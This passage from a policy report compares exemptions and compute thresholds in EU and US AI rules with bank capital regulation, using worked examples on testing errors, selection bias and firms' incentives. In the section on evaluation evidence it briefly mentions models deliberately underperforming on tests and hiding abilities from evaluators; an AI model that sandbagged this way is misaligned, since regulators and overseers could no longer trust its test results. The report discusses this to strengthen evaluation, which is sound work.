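- There are no other reasonable grounds to believe that its risks are unacceptable.

The new model must not create a materially different route to harm. It must score no higher than the reference model on short benchmarks of general and dangerous abilities, apart from negligible or harmless differences. It must also have no known differences, including in its safeguards, that could materially increase the risk. The developer compares the models separately for each risk, so a cheaper version of a company's best model might qualify in biology but not in cybersecurity.

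A model that qualifies gets relief from four duties:

- The developer doesn't have to arrange independent outside evaluations for that risk before release.
- It doesn't have to give outside evaluators free access to study that risk after release.
- It doesn't have to publish a summary of its report on the model.
- If the model is among its most capable and qualifies for every risk, it doesn't have to update the report every six months.

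The developer must still assess the risks itself, apply safeguards, report incidents and send the AI Office a report that justifies the comparison. If the reference model later loses that status, the developer has six months to find another or do the work it skipped.

The first condition is the weakest because a model released before July 2025 can serve as a reference even if nobody assessed it to the Code's standard. Claude Opus 4 could qualify, for example, although Anthropic released it under stricter safeguards because it was unsure how dangerous the model was. The rule is still stricter than it first looks, since a new model with the same abilities but weaker filters would fail the comparison.

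The Code also doesn't clearly prevent gradual drift. If a model that used the lighter route can become a reference, and each new model scores one percentage point higher than the last, the tenth will be ten points above the model that outsiders tested. Requiring every comparison to use a fully tested model as the reference would solve this.

Most large developers can use the provision. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the Code's signatories. X signed only the safety chapter, but that chapter contains the provision. Meta hasn't signed and would have to justify lighter testing another way.

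### How these routes differ from a bank's permission

| | EU rebuttal | Code of Practice | Bank's IRB permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The Commission | The developer, which must justify its decision to the AI Office | The bank's supervisor |
| What it covers | One model | One risk of one model | A portfolio of loans |
| What changes | All systemic-risk duties end | Less outside testing and publication | The bank's estimates enter the formula |
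| What limits the relief | The basic duties of all general-purpose models | All the other duties remain | The output floor |

A bank with IRB permission stays under the same capital rule, and its own estimates can raise or lower the requirement, whereas a developer's rebuttal can only reduce its duties, and does so in a single step. If the Commission wrongly accepts the rebuttal, there is no equivalent of the 72.5% floor to limit the error.

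The relief in the Code is closer to IRB permission in that it changes how the developer assesses risk without ending the assessment. The two differ because a bank can't approve its own model.

California, New York and Illinois offer no comparable route, but an exception is less necessary there because the developer of a harmless model can write a framework that requires few safeguards.

### What evidence an exception would need

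A regulator that let developers earn an exception would need to know that a dangerous capability was absent, not just that testers had failed to find it. That depends on elicitation, which means bringing out a model's full capabilities, for example by giving it better tools, more time to reason or additional training.

The Code of Practice sets a high standard for model evaluations. Evaluators must be at least as good at eliciting the model's capabilities as the people who might misuse it, and must minimize the chance that the model deliberately underperforms. They need access to a version with as few safeguards as possible, enough computing power, and enough time, which the Code suggests is at least 20 business days in most cases. The guidelines set no such standard for a rebuttal and accept forecasts. A developer could therefore leave the systemic-risk class on weaker evidence than a routine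 assessment within the class requires, unless the Commission asks for more.

A numerical example shows why elicitation matters. Suppose 100 models are above the threshold and 10 of them have a dangerous capability. The tests detect it in 8 of the 10 and give false positives for 9 of the 90 harmless models. The developers of the 83 models with clean results then apply for an exception. Two of those 83 models, or 2.4%, are dangerous.

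That is still enough to justify the higher tier, because the threshold is 1% under the earlier illustrative figures for the cost and benefit of safeguards. The figure would fall below 1% only if the tests missed no more than about one dangerous model in twelve. A regulator could estimate how many they miss by training some models to hide a known ability and asking evaluators to find it. The estimate would be rough, since a model that hides an ability without such training might be easier or harder to catch.

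Forecasts need a different check, based on the developer's track record. German banks had to use a model in their own business for three years before they could use it to calculate capital. Similarly, a regulator could accept scaling analyses only from developers whose registered forecasts for several earlier models had turned out to be right. Newcomers would be excluded from this route, but they could still submit test results after training.

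Some evidence could come from how the developer built the model. For example, a low score on biology tests is more believable if the developer removed technical biology from the training data. But if the model can be downloaded, anyone who does so could train it on the missing material, so evaluators should also try to restore the ability with as much extra training as an attacker could afford.

#### Proof for one version

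The European Commission counts a developer's later work on a model as part of the same model, so a decision to accept the developer's arguments would also cover later versions until the developer reported a substantial change. The developer would be the first to judge whether a change was substantial. This is risky because relatively little extra compute can change a model substantially. DeepSeek used about a fifth more compute to turn an existing model into R1, one of the noteworthy frontier models of its time.

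An exception should apply to one version of a model, with stated tools and a stated limit on run-time compute, and should lapse if any of these change. Under the Code of Practice, further training, new tools and more run-time compute are already reasons to update a model's report, and the developer must finish the update before releasing a deliberate change. A developer can't enforce such limits once people have downloaded the parameters, so the evidence for an open model would have to cover whatever tools and compute users might add.

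Deciding when a modified model counts as new is hard, and compute may be the wrong measure. The expert studies listed by the European Commission (2025) include a framework that uses changes in a model's behavior. That framework would suit this purpose better than the one-third compute rule for modifications by other firms, because R1's additional training would have stayed well below that rule's threshold.

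Even an unchanged model may need to be reassessed, because people find better ways to use it. An exception could expire after six months, which is how often the Code requires updated reports on a developer's most capable models.

### Duties that should survive an exception

The output floor limits the damage if a bank's models are wrong, and the standardized calculation behind it gives the supervisor a benchmark for them. A counterpart in AI law would have to limit the damage from a mistaken exception or help the regulator discover the mistake. Incident reporting, protection of the model's parameters and outside testing are plausible candidates. Mondaq reports that the AI Office's first safety requests covered security and outside evaluations, among other subjects.

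Incident reporting is the easiest duty to defend. It places little burden on a developer if nothing happens, and it lets the regulator check its exceptions against experience. Under the Code, developers have two days to report that a model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death. At present, an accepted rebuttal ends this duty. The developer must still report a substantial change in the facts behind the decision, but it no longer has to do the monitoring that might reveal one.

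However, incident reporting is a poor substitute for a floor, which puts capital in place before a loss. A report comes after the harm, and it depends on someone connecting that harm to the model, which is difficult when people run a downloaded copy on their own computers.

Protecting the parameters is closer to a floor because it has to be in place before a theft. If the regulator withdraws an exception, the developer can add filters to a model it still controls but not to a stolen copy. The main objection is the cost. The Code's minimum standard is protection against attackers comparable to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend. This requires encryption, background checks and strict control of every copy, which would be a heavy burden for a small company with a harmless model.

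The duty to protect parameters from theft also makes no sense for a developer that intends to publish them. The Code ends the duty on publication and exempts any model less capable than one that people can already download. That exemption is sensible because a thief would gain little, but the comparison should cover each dangerous ability, since a model that is worse than a public one overall could still be better at designing pathogens.

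Outside testing best matches the floor's other function, which is to provide a second figure, from the standardized calculation, that the bank can't choose. A developer that applies for an exception chooses which evidence to submit, so a test by someone else would provide a similar check. German banks' approved models still understated risk, which supports keeping such a check.

The Code does the opposite and waives outside testing first. This is reasonable if outsiders have already tested the reference model, but a model from before July 2025 may never have had such a test. Qualified evaluators are also scarce, and the Code lets a developer proceed without one if a proper search, such as a public call open for 20 business days, finds nobody suitable. Giving outsiders deep access to a model also creates a security risk. A short set of prescribed tests at each renewal would preserve the second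 figure without requiring a full evaluation every time.

Incident reporting and these short tests should therefore apply to every exempted model. Developers should also have to protect a model's parameters until they show that theft would add nothing to what is already public. These three requirements together still wouldn't guarantee a minimum level of safety in the way that the 72.5% floor guarantees a minimum amount of capital, because nobody knows how much risk each one removes.

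### The case for no exception at all

The strongest argument against an exemption is that most duties above the threshold exist to find out whether a model is dangerous. A developer can't responsibly prove that it should be exempt from a risk assessment without doing most of that assessment. An exemption therefore saves much work only for a developer that did the assessment badly, and it removes the duties most likely to expose the mistake.

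The risk also grows with each exception. If a regulator granted 30 exceptions and each had an independent 2.4% chance of covering a dangerous model, there would be a 52% chance that at least one did. The regulator might not be able to correct the error, since it cannot recall parameters that people have already downloaded.

A regulator also doesn't need individual exceptions to help developers of harmless models. Raising the threshold would remove many models from the default tier at once, while the AI Office's small safety unit would have to examine rebuttals one by one. The Code's principle that scrutiny should be proportionate to risk already allows a shorter assessment for a weaker model. Without exceptions, developers would also spend their money on testing models instead of arguing about how to classify them.

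This argument is convincing for notification and risk assessment, and it suggests that the EU could abolish its rebuttal procedure with little harm to anyone if it kept the threshold up to date. It is much less convincing for the preset safeguards of a default tier. Filters that block biologists' legitimate questions do continuing harm if the model could never have helped build a weapon, and without an exemption procedure they would stay in place regardless of the evidence. A developer should therefore be able to remove a particular safeguard by showing that it is unnecessary, but should still have to keep checking for the danger it guards against.

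## How developers respond to thresholds and exemptions

A compute threshold with an exemption procedure gives developers two ways to avoid regulatory duties. A developer planning a training run near the threshold can stay below it, and a developer above it can try to persuade the regulator that its model is harmless. Banks have faced both kinds of choice. American banks take on extra duties when they grow past certain sizes, and many banks under Basel II could choose whether to build their own risk models.

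### What banks do near a size threshold

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 added duties for banks at two asset thresholds. Above $10 billion, a bank had to run yearly stress tests, set up a risk committee, report to a new consumer regulator and accept a cap on its debit-card fees. Above $50 billion, it also faced stricter capital and liquidity rules and had to plan for its own winding-up.

*Watch what they do, not what they say* (Alvero, Ando and Xiao, 2021) found unusually many banks just below $10 billion and $50 billion in assets. There were no such clusters before the Act, or at $20 billion and $40 billion, so a preference for round numbers can't explain them. The growth a bank gives up to avoid a rule shows roughly what the rule would cost it. The paper used this to estimate that the duties were equivalent to a 0.41% tax on the profits of banks with more than $10 billion in assets, and another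 0.11% for those above $50 billion. For a bank with $50 billion in assets, that is about $4.2 million a year, much less than banks' own estimates implied.

Banks stay below a threshold mostly by growing more slowly. Bouwman, Hu and Johnson (2018), in *Differential bank behaviors around the Dodd–Frank Act size thresholds*, found that banks just below the thresholds expanded their assets and loans more slowly and charged higher rates on commercial loans. Ballew, Iselin and Nicoletti (2021), in *Accounting-based thresholds and growth decisions in the banking industry*, studied only the $10 billion threshold, because banks near $50 billion made too few acquisitions to study. Banks approaching $10 billion took in fewer new deposits, then crossed the threshold quickly by buying another bank. Their return on assets fell while they waited, and the banks they bought were larger and riskier than usual.

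The two studies disagree about lending. Ballew and colleagues found that the slower growth reduced banks' holdings of securities, not their loans, and saw no change in loan rates. They point out that Bouwman and colleagues relied on syndicated loans, which come mostly from the largest banks. But both found that the threshold affected growth. The effect was mainly a delay, since only three of the 93 banks that had reached $8 billion before 2015 were still below $10 billion at the end of 2016.

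Regulators later removed the $50 billion threshold and introduced new ones at $100 billion, $250 billion and $700 billion, each with a smaller set of additional duties. According to the Cleveland Fed's *The Effect of Size Thresholds on Large Banks* (2026), the cluster of banks below $50 billion shrank, and banks crossed that line about twice as often. A new cluster appeared below the $100 billion threshold, at which banks take on new kinds of duty. The cluster below the $250 billion threshold, at which existing duties mostly become stricter, was less pronounced. Few banks are this large, but the pattern suggests that smaller increases in duties cause less avoidance.

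### Whether AI developers cluster below the thresholds

No published study appears to have found AI developers clustering below 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP, or even to have tested for it. This lack of findings is weak evidence that developers don't cluster there, because the available data could hardly show it if they did.

Epoch AI has identified 33 publicly disclosed models that it estimates were trained with at least 10^25 FLOP. Its *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected only 10 notable models above the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP by 2026. As *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) points out, most well-known commercial developers don't disclose their training compute, so outsiders have to estimate it. If an estimate can be wrong by a factor of two, a model trained with 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP could appear anywhere between 5 × 10^24 and 2 × 10^25, and a cluster of models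 just below the 10^25 threshold would look like an even spread.

Training a model with compute just below a threshold is also weak evidence that the developer was avoiding it. *Data-Centric AI Governance* puts Meta's Llama 3 70B at 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, not far below the EU threshold. But Meta trained the largest Llama 3.1 model with almost four times the threshold, so it was evidently not trying to avoid the duties. Developers also have other reasons to limit compute, such as cost and, in China, a shortage of chips. A proper test would compare the years before and after the law and look for similar clusters of models around other values, such as 3 × 10^25. The European Commission could do this more reliably than outsiders by asking developers below the threshold for their compute figures.

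Developers may not cluster much below a compute threshold. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that compliance would cost only a small fraction of a frontier model's development budget. The bank evidence weakens this argument, since banks clustered visibly even when the duties cost only about half a percent of profits. The growth of training compute is a better reason to expect little clustering. If the largest training runs grow 4.5-fold a year, a developer that stayed at 10^25 FLOP would fall another factor of ten behind about every 18 months.

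Developers just above the threshold would lose much less capability by dropping below it. On the illustrative trend of eight index points for each tenfold increase in compute, cutting a run from 1.1 × 10^25 to 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP would lower the model's score by less than half a point. Cutting from 5 × 10^26 to the same level would lower it by almost 14 points, roughly a year of progress at the frontier. Any clustering should therefore appear among developers behind the frontier. There might also be few runs just above the threshold, because a developer that accepts the duties can use much more compute without taking on new ones, much as banks crossed $10 billion with a large acquisition.

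The bank studies apply more directly to the $500 million revenue test in the American state laws, because that test also measures company size. Dodd-Frank prevents a banking group from avoiding its threshold by splitting into smaller banks, and California similarly counts the revenue of a developer's affiliates. But a successful AI company can pass $500 million within a year or two, so holding back sales would be an expensive way to postpone the duties.

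### How counting rules change the choice of method

A developer can also stay below a compute threshold by improving its model in ways that don't count toward it. The Brussels think tank CERRE (2025) argues that compute thresholds depart from technological neutrality, the principle that a law shouldn't favor one technique over another. Any rule about what counts as training compute makes some methods more attractive than others.

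Suppose a developer has used 8 × 10^24 FLOP and wants to improve its model. It could add 4 × 10^24 FLOP of training for about $2.8 million at Heim and Koessler's prices, or get the same improvement by letting the model compute for longer on each task, which would cost $4 million over the model's lifetime. Without a threshold, the developer would choose the extra training. If crossing the threshold brings duties that cost more than $1.2 million, it will choose the run-time compute instead. The model is just as capable, but the developer has spent more and the regulator receives no notification.

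It would be hard to tell how often developers shift to run-time compute to stay under a threshold, because they are already turning to it for technical reasons. A broad rule for counting compute reduces the threshold's influence on which methods developers choose, but only for methods used in training.

### When an exemption is worth seeking

Once a model is above the threshold, its developer has to decide whether leaving the default is worth the expense. Some costs arise for every application, such as running the tests and answering the regulator's questions. Others arise only once, such as hiring evaluators and building secure test facilities. For a developer with n similar models, applying pays if:

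n × (q × S − V) > F

S is the saving from one exemption, q is the chance that the regulator grants it, V is the cost of one application, and F is the one-time cost.

Suppose an exemption saves $8 million, an application costs $2 million and has a 50% chance of success, and there is a one-time cost of $10 million. Each application has an expected net gain of $2 million, so a developer needs more than five models to expect a profit. A company with twelve models would expect to gain $14 million, while one with two models would expect to lose $6 million and so stays on the default, even if its models are just as safe.

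How much work an application takes and how likely it is to succeed also depend on what the developer has to prove. According to the law firm Quinn Emanuel, a developer in the EU can show either that its model lacks high-impact capabilities or that the model poses no systemic risk despite having them. Benchmark results may be enough for a weak model, but showing that a highly capable one is harmless would take much more work and would succeed less often.

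### How the choice favors large firms

Large banks had the same advantage under Basel II. *Bank Size and Risk-Taking under Basel II* (Hakenes and Schnabel, 2006) models its effect on competitors. In the model, one large bank competes for deposits with many small banks, each in its own town. Every bank chooses between a safe project and a risky one that pays more if it succeeds but less on average, and depositors can't see which one it chose. The standardized approach requires the same capital for both projects. The IRB approach requires less for the safe project and more for the risky one, but adopting it has a fixed cost.

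If every bank must use the IRB approach, the model predicts safer banks, because the risky project now requires more capital. Small banks may even gain market share. The result changes if banks can choose whether to use it and only the large bank finds the fixed cost worth paying. Its lower capital requirement lets it offer depositors a higher interest rate, and the small banks have to raise their own rates to keep up.

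In a simplified example with invented numbers, a small bank takes €100 of deposits. Its safe project returns €110, and its risky project returns €116 or €90 with equal probability, an average of €103. If the risky project returns €90, the bank earns nothing and the depositors bear the loss.

| Bank owes depositors | Profit from the safe project | Expected profit from the risky project |
|---|---|---|
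| €103 | €7.00 | €6.50 |
| €105 | €5.00 | €5.50 |

At €103 the bank prefers the safe project. Once competition raises the figure to €105, it prefers the risky one, even though the project hasn't changed. A rule that rewards the large bank for measuring its risk can therefore make the small banks more dangerous and can increase total risk.

This result depends on the strong assumptions that the risk weights are correct and that banks have only two projects to choose from. Hakenes and Schnabel acknowledge that if banks could adjust their risk gradually, the large bank might become safer and the effect on total risk would be unclear. In *The Basel II Accord*, Feess and Hege (2004) use another model and find that banks using internal ratings gain market share if they are well capitalized or have little to gain from taking risks, but that stronger incentives to take risks limit how large these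 banks should be.

Pressure on margins could affect AI developers much as it affects banks, even though developers don't take deposits. If exemptions let a large company charge less, a smaller competitor still paying to meet the full default obligations might cut safety work that the law doesn't require. The lighter route in the EU's Code of Practice already favors companies with many models, because they can use their own earlier models as references.

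Stricter evidence rules would widen this gap by raising the fixed cost. Hakenes and Schnabel suggest that large banks may have lobbied for a sophisticated IRB approach partly because small banks couldn't afford it. They think the easiest of the remedies they consider would be for small banks to pool their data and share rating systems. AI developers could likewise share a set of tests, or a public institute could run them for a fee. The tests would have to stay confidential because developers could train on leaked questions.

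### Exempting the luckiest models

An exemption procedure can go wrong even if every developer is honest. Suppose 1,000 models all have a true risk score of 100. The assessment is right on average, but its errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20. The regulator exempts any model that scores below 80.

A score of 80 is one standard deviation below the true value, so about 16% of the models, or 159, qualify by luck. Their average reported score is:

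100 − 20 × (0.242 / 0.159) ≈ 69.5

Here 0.242 is the height of the standard bell curve one standard deviation above its center, and 0.159 is the share of the area under the curve beyond that point. The exempted models appear about 30% safer than the rest, but their true score is still 100. If the regulator retested them all, their scores would average about 100.

Some models are in fact safer than others, so a low score is some evidence of safety. If true scores also varied around 100 with a standard deviation of 20, about 24% of models would qualify. Their reported scores would average 63 and their true scores about 82. Half of the apparent improvement would be real, but their average true score would still be above the exemption threshold.

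Selection makes scores too low even if nobody responds to the incentive, and any bias from the incentive adds to that error. This makes selection a different problem from the bias in the German banks' estimates.

### Repeat tests, margins and advance commitment

The regulator could require several tests and use the average. With four independent tests, the standard deviation of the average falls from 20 to 10, and only about 2% of models with a true score of 100 qualify. The regulator could also add a margin by exempting only models that score well below the real limit. The table compares these rules for a model with a true score of 100, which should stay on the default, and one with a true score of 70, which should leave it.

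| Rule for an exemption | True score 100 | True score 70 |
|---|---|---|
| One test below 80 | 16% exempted | 69% exempted |
| One test below 60 | 2% exempted | 31% exempted |
| Average of four tests below 80 | 2% exempted | 84% exempted |
| Best of four tests below 80 | 50% exempted | 99% exempted |

A margin keeps out the riskier model but also rejects most models that deserve an exemption. Averaging several tests reduces both wrongful exemptions and wrongful rejections, so it is the better remedy if the tests are affordable. But it reduces only errors that differ between tests. If every test misses the same ability, the average misses it too. For example, if all the tests share an error with a standard deviation of 12, adding tests cannot reduce the share of wrongly exempted models below about 5%.

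As the last row shows, the riskier model's chance of an exemption rises to 50% if its developer can run four tests and submit the best one. Developers should therefore also have to register the model version, the tests and the number of attempts before seeing any results, and then report every result.

Advance commitment also discourages weak applications. Suppose that, as before, an exemption saves $8 million and an application costs $2 million, of which the test accounts for $300,000. The developer knows that its model's true score is 100. If it can take one test privately and apply only after a lucky score, it can expect to gain about $700,000:

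0.159 × ($8m − $1.7m) − $0.3m ≈ $0.7m

If this developer has to commit to the full $2 million before the test, it can expect to lose about $700,000, so it has no reason to apply. The developer of a model with a true score of 70 would still expect to gain about $3.5 million. Applying is then some evidence that a model is safe, as long as developers have a fair idea of how risky their models are.

### How a strict default can pay for better tests

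The prospect of an exemption also gives developers a reason to improve measurement. Hakenes and Schnabel describe the lower capital requirements for safe projects as a possible "implicit subsidy" for banks that adopt the IRB approach. A strict default for AI models could similarly encourage developers to pay for good evidence.

For the model with a true score of 70, averaging four tests instead of relying on one raises the chance of an exemption from 69% to 84%. The three extra tests cost $900,000. If an exemption saves $8 million, the increase is worth about $1.2 million, so the developer would pay for them. If the default were milder and an exemption saved only $4 million, the increase would be worth $600,000 and the developer would run only one test.

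The developer of the riskier model, by contrast, benefits from less accurate testing. More accurate testing reduces its chance of an exemption from 16% to 2% and lowers its expected savings by about $1.1 million. A strict default therefore encourages better measurement only among developers who expect good results, so the regulator has to require the same tests of every applicant.

A stricter default would also increase the incentive to stay just below the threshold. If the duties above it cost $10 million instead of $5 million, more developers would find it worthwhile to shrink a training run or switch to methods that don't count toward the threshold. Introducing the duties in steps, as in the earlier sketch of default tiers, would limit this incentive.

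## Simple rules or risk-sensitive models under deep uncertainty

Banks' own models understated risk partly because low estimates saved the banks money. Even if every firm were honest, a detailed model could still predict worse than a crude rule when data are scarce, so a regulator may measure risk better by ignoring some of the available information.

In *The dog and the frisbee*, presented at a central-banking symposium in Jackson Hole, Wyoming, Haldane and Madouros (2012) of the Bank of England argued that bank regulators should look for simple rules instead of trying to calculate every risk. Their example was a dog, which can catch a frisbee without solving any equations, by running at a speed that keeps the angle of its gaze roughly constant.

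### Risk and uncertainty

This argument draws on the distinction between risk and uncertainty that the economist Frank Knight made in 1921. Under risk, people know the probabilities, either by reasoning, as with dice, or from a long record, as with the share of bottles that burst in a champagne factory. Under uncertainty, nobody knows the probabilities, and there may be no way to find them.

The Bank of England paper *Taking uncertainty seriously* (Aikman, Galesic and colleagues, 2014) gives three reasons for treating financial crises as uncertain rather than as calculable risks. Crises are rare, so there are few precedents. Small differences at the start can lead to very different outcomes. And people's beliefs about the economy affect what happens to it. Ordinary company defaults are closer to calculable risks, since banks see many of them every year.

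Ignoring information can improve a prediction when people have to estimate the probabilities from a small sample. If the probabilities are known, ignoring information may save effort but can't improve the prediction.

### Why a crude rule can predict better

Statisticians divide a method's average squared error into three parts:

prediction error = bias² + variance + noise

Bias is how far a method's estimates are from the truth on average. Variance is how much the estimates would change with a different sample. Noise is the part of the error that no method can remove. A detailed model usually has little bias, but it has many numbers to estimate, so with little data it fits accidents of the sample as well as real patterns. Statisticians call this overfitting.

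Aikman and colleagues use London's temperature over a year to illustrate how simple models can predict better than flexible ones. If someone fits curves to 30 noisy observations, the most flexible curves come closest to those points but predict the rest of the year badly. A fairly simple curve predicts best, and even one too simple to have the right shape beats a very flexible one.

The same thing can happen with loans. Suppose a bank sorts its borrowers into 20 classes whose true default rates average 2%, with a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points. It can estimate each class's rate separately from last year's defaults, or use the overall average for every class. The table gives each method's typical error in percentage points, assuming defaults are independent.

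| Borrowers in each class | Separate estimates | Overall average |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.40 | 0.59 |
| 1,000 | 0.44 | 0.51 |
| 10,000 | 0.14 | 0.50 |

With 100 borrowers in each class, the overall average is more than twice as accurate as separate estimates, even though it ignores real differences between the classes. Separate estimates become more accurate only above about 740 borrowers per class.

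### The portfolio result

The best-known example from finance is how to divide savings among several investments. The textbook method, which Harry Markowitz introduced in 1952, weighs each investment's expected return against its risk. For 25 investments, it needs 350 estimates: 25 average returns, 25 variances, and 300 covariances, which measure how each pair moves together. The simple alternative, called 1/N, puts the same amount into each investment and needs no estimates.

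*Optimal Versus Naive Diversification* (DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal, 2009) compared the 1/N rule, which divides money equally among N assets, with 14 other models, including several designed to reduce estimation error. It used seven datasets and tested each model on data not used to fit it. No model was consistently better than 1/N on return relative to risk, value to a cautious investor, or the amount of trading required.

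DeMiguel and colleagues also simulated how much data the textbook method would need to outperform the simple rule. It needed about 3,000 months (250 years) with 25 investments and about 6,000 months with 50.

Gelmini and Uberti (2024) replicated the comparison in *The Equally Weighted Portfolio Still Remains a Challenging Benchmark* and still found 1/N hard to beat. On the other side of the debate, Li examined 13 optimized methods that supposedly outperform 1/N and cautioned that a small number of datasets can give a biased picture.

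Haldane and Madouros apply the result to banks. They estimate that a large bank's models for loans and trading together could contain several million estimated parameters. The loan models typically rely on 20 to 30 years of data and the trading models on less than five. They ask how much data millions of parameters would require if 350 require 250 years. This is a useful warning, but the 250-year figure doesn't carry over to default rates, because it comes from a simulation based on American shares, and average share returns are notoriously hard to estimate.

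### The leverage ratio as a predictor of bank failure

The closest thing to 1/N in bank regulation is the leverage ratio:

leverage ratio = capital / total assets

The leverage ratio counts every asset in full, however safe it is. Suppose a bank has €100 billion of assets, €3 billion of capital and an average risk weight of 30%. Its capital is 10% of its risk-weighted assets, which looks comfortable, but its leverage ratio is only 3%. If its assets lost 3% of their value, it would have no capital left.

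Haldane and Madouros tested which ratio, measured at the end of 2006, better predicted which large banks failed in the financial crisis. They counted a bank as failed if it went through a formal rescue or wind-up, or needed government intervention. Aikman and colleagues later ran a similar test on a slightly larger group of banks.

| Sample | Failures | Leverage ratio | Risk-weighted ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
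| About 100 global banks with over $100 billion of assets (Haldane and Madouros) | 37 | Predicted failure | No significant relation |
| 116 large banks in 25 countries (Aikman and colleagues) | 42 | Stronger predictor | Weaker predictor |
| About 8,500 American banks, mostly small (Haldane and Madouros) | 442 | No significant relation | Predicted failure |

Among the 100 global banks, the failed banks had leverage ratios that were on average 1.2 percentage points lower than those of the survivors. Aikman and colleagues found that a leverage ratio of 4.15% best separated the two groups. About 74% of the failed banks were below that level, compared with 35% of the survivors, a gap of 39 points. The best threshold for the risk-weighted ratio produced a gap of only about 22 points.

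This evidence is limited. The two samples of large banks overlap heavily and cover a single crisis, and Aikman and colleagues chose the 4.15% threshold after they knew which banks had failed.

Aikman and colleagues point out that the risk-weighted ratios of 2006 still used Basel I's few fixed weights. The tests therefore compared crude weights with no weights, and they don't show how internal models would have done. The weighted measure, an early form of today's standardized approach, did worse. This should concern anyone designing default tiers for AI, because a crude classification by risk can predict worse than no classification.

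The reversed result for American banks may help to explain why. Haldane and Madouros offer two explanations. Small regional banks may be easier to assess, so that risk weights work well for them. Or American banks, which already had to meet a leverage requirement, may have bought riskier assets to earn more within that limit, which would make the leverage ratio a worse predictor of failure. Aikman and colleagues found that the leverage ratio also did relatively poorly for the American banks in their sample, which were large and complicated. This favors the second explanation. If that explanation is right, the leverage ratio predicted failure best where no regulator had yet used it as a limit.

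### A simulation of internal models

Aikman and colleagues tested internal models with a simulation. They recombined ten-year blocks of Moody's default rates for company bonds from 1920 to 2011 into 100 artificial histories. They then calculated required capital under Basel I, Basel II's standardized approach and the IRB approach for a portfolio resembling those of four large British banks. For the IRB approach, they estimated each probability of default from the previous five years.

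Losses exceeded the IRB capital in about 1% of years, ten times as often as the approach is meant to allow, but never exceeded the capital required under either simple method. This was partly because the IRB approach required only two-thirds as much capital. But the standardized approach still did better when Aikman and colleagues scaled its weights down to match the IRB approach's average capital.

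The IRB approach did badly because its estimates fell after a few calm years, which left the bank with too little capital when defaults returned. The Basel Committee allowed estimates based on as little as five years of data, but the approach met its target with about 20 years. A simple floor on the estimates, set at half the historical default rate, also helped. With the floor, losses never exceeded capital on loans rated B or better, and the required capital was generally lower than under the standardized approach.

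The ranking reversed for the riskiest loans, rated CCC or below. Losses on these loans exceeded capital in about 6% of years under the IRB approach, 19% under the standardized approach and 30% under Basel I. The IRB approach required two to three times as much capital for them. These loans default often enough to provide clear data for estimating the model.

The simulation also assumes that banks don't respond to the rules, so it leaves out both the understated estimates found in Germany and the ways banks exploit fixed weights.

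### How banks adapt to a simple rule

The main objection to a leverage ratio is that it requires the same amount of capital for risky assets as for safe ones. Suppose a bank holds €100 billion of home loans with a risk weight of 20%. It needs €1.6 billion of capital under the 8% risk-weighted rule and €3 billion under Basel III's minimum leverage ratio of 3%, assuming both rules count the same kind of capital. The bank could replace these loans with riskier ones, up to an average weight of 37.5%, without needing more capital.

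The BSA, which represents British building societies, raised this objection to a review of the leverage ratio. Its members mostly make home loans, so they have an interest in the outcome. But the BSA is right that some banks failed without being highly leveraged. The American bank Wachovia had a leverage ratio of 5.6%, well above the 4.15% line. It failed partly because it held many subprime mortgages, which are loans to borrowers with poor credit records.

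In the theoretical model in *The leverage ratio, risk-taking and bank stability* (Acosta Smith, Grill and Lang, 2017), banks bound by a leverage requirement do take more risk, but the additional capital more than makes up for it, so the banks become more stable. Tests on a large sample of EU banks confirmed this, according to the abstract in Finadium's *BoE working paper*.

The leverage ratio may still become a worse warning signal once banks manage their business around it. Aikman and colleagues accept this, but reply that firms also try to get around complicated rules, and that supervisors find this harder to notice. The German banks are a good example, since their supervisors had approved every model.

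The practical answer has been to use both ratios. Haldane and Madouros wanted to remove internal models from the rules, but they also suggested putting the leverage ratio and a simpler risk-weighted ratio on a more equal footing. In the example, the bank can take on more risk only until its average risk weight reaches 37.5%, where the risk-weighted requirement takes over. In a 2013 discussion paper, the Basel Committee also argued for keeping both ratios. According to the consultancy FedFin, the committee's chair had claimed that Basel III met Haldane's standard of simplicity because it contained a leverage rule. That claim is hard to accept, because adding a simple rule to a complicated system doesn't simplify the system, although it does make it safer.

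A simple rule also has to be set at the right level. Haldane and Madouros calculated that the largest banks would have needed a leverage ratio above 7% to guard against failure in the crisis. The level that best balanced missed failures against false alarms was about 4%. Both are higher than the 3% in Basel III.

### Whether the argument applies to frontier AI

Four features of frontier AI affect whether a simple rule would work better than a detailed risk model. There are few observations and no record of catastrophic losses, the technology changes quickly, and developers respond to the rules.

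#### Few observations

Only a few dozen known models had passed 10^25 FLOP by 2025. Haldane and Madouros tested how a small sample affects a detailed model. Their model predicted the failure of American banks from five standard indicators: capital, loan quality, efficiency, earnings and liquidity. They fitted it to random samples of banks and tested it on about 4,300 others.

With samples of 100 banks, of which about five would have failed, the five-indicator model did worse than any single indicator, and even worse than assigning every bank the average failure rate. With 1,000 banks and about 50 failures, it did better than the average but still worse than a model that used only liquidity. A formula for AI risk that combined compute, autonomy, reach and several test scores would face the same problem with far less data.

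#### No record of catastrophic losses

There have been no AI catastrophes to learn from, so nobody can estimate how much weight each factor should have. This is another reason to keep a rule simple, but it also makes it hard to know which simple rule to choose. Aikman and colleagues compared eleven indicators, and some simple ones, such as the growth of a bank's assets and its share of liquid assets, predicted bank failure poorly. They could tell the good indicators from the bad only because 42 banks had failed. Haldane and Madouros also stress that good rules of thumb come from long experience, and no AI regulator has any experience of catastrophes.

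However, a risk model can use expert judgment instead of learning from past losses. Touzet and colleagues propose that developers map each path from a dangerous capability to harm and have experts estimate the probability of each step. Regulators would then compare the result with a preset limit. This avoids overfitting, but errors in the estimates can multiply. If a path has five steps and each estimate could be off by a factor of two, the result could be off by a factor of 32. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the result would typically be off by a factor of four or five.

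Such a model can still be useful for finding the step where a safeguard would help most, because that doesn't require an accurate total. It is much less suitable for deciding whether a developer has to take precautions at all.

#### Fast change

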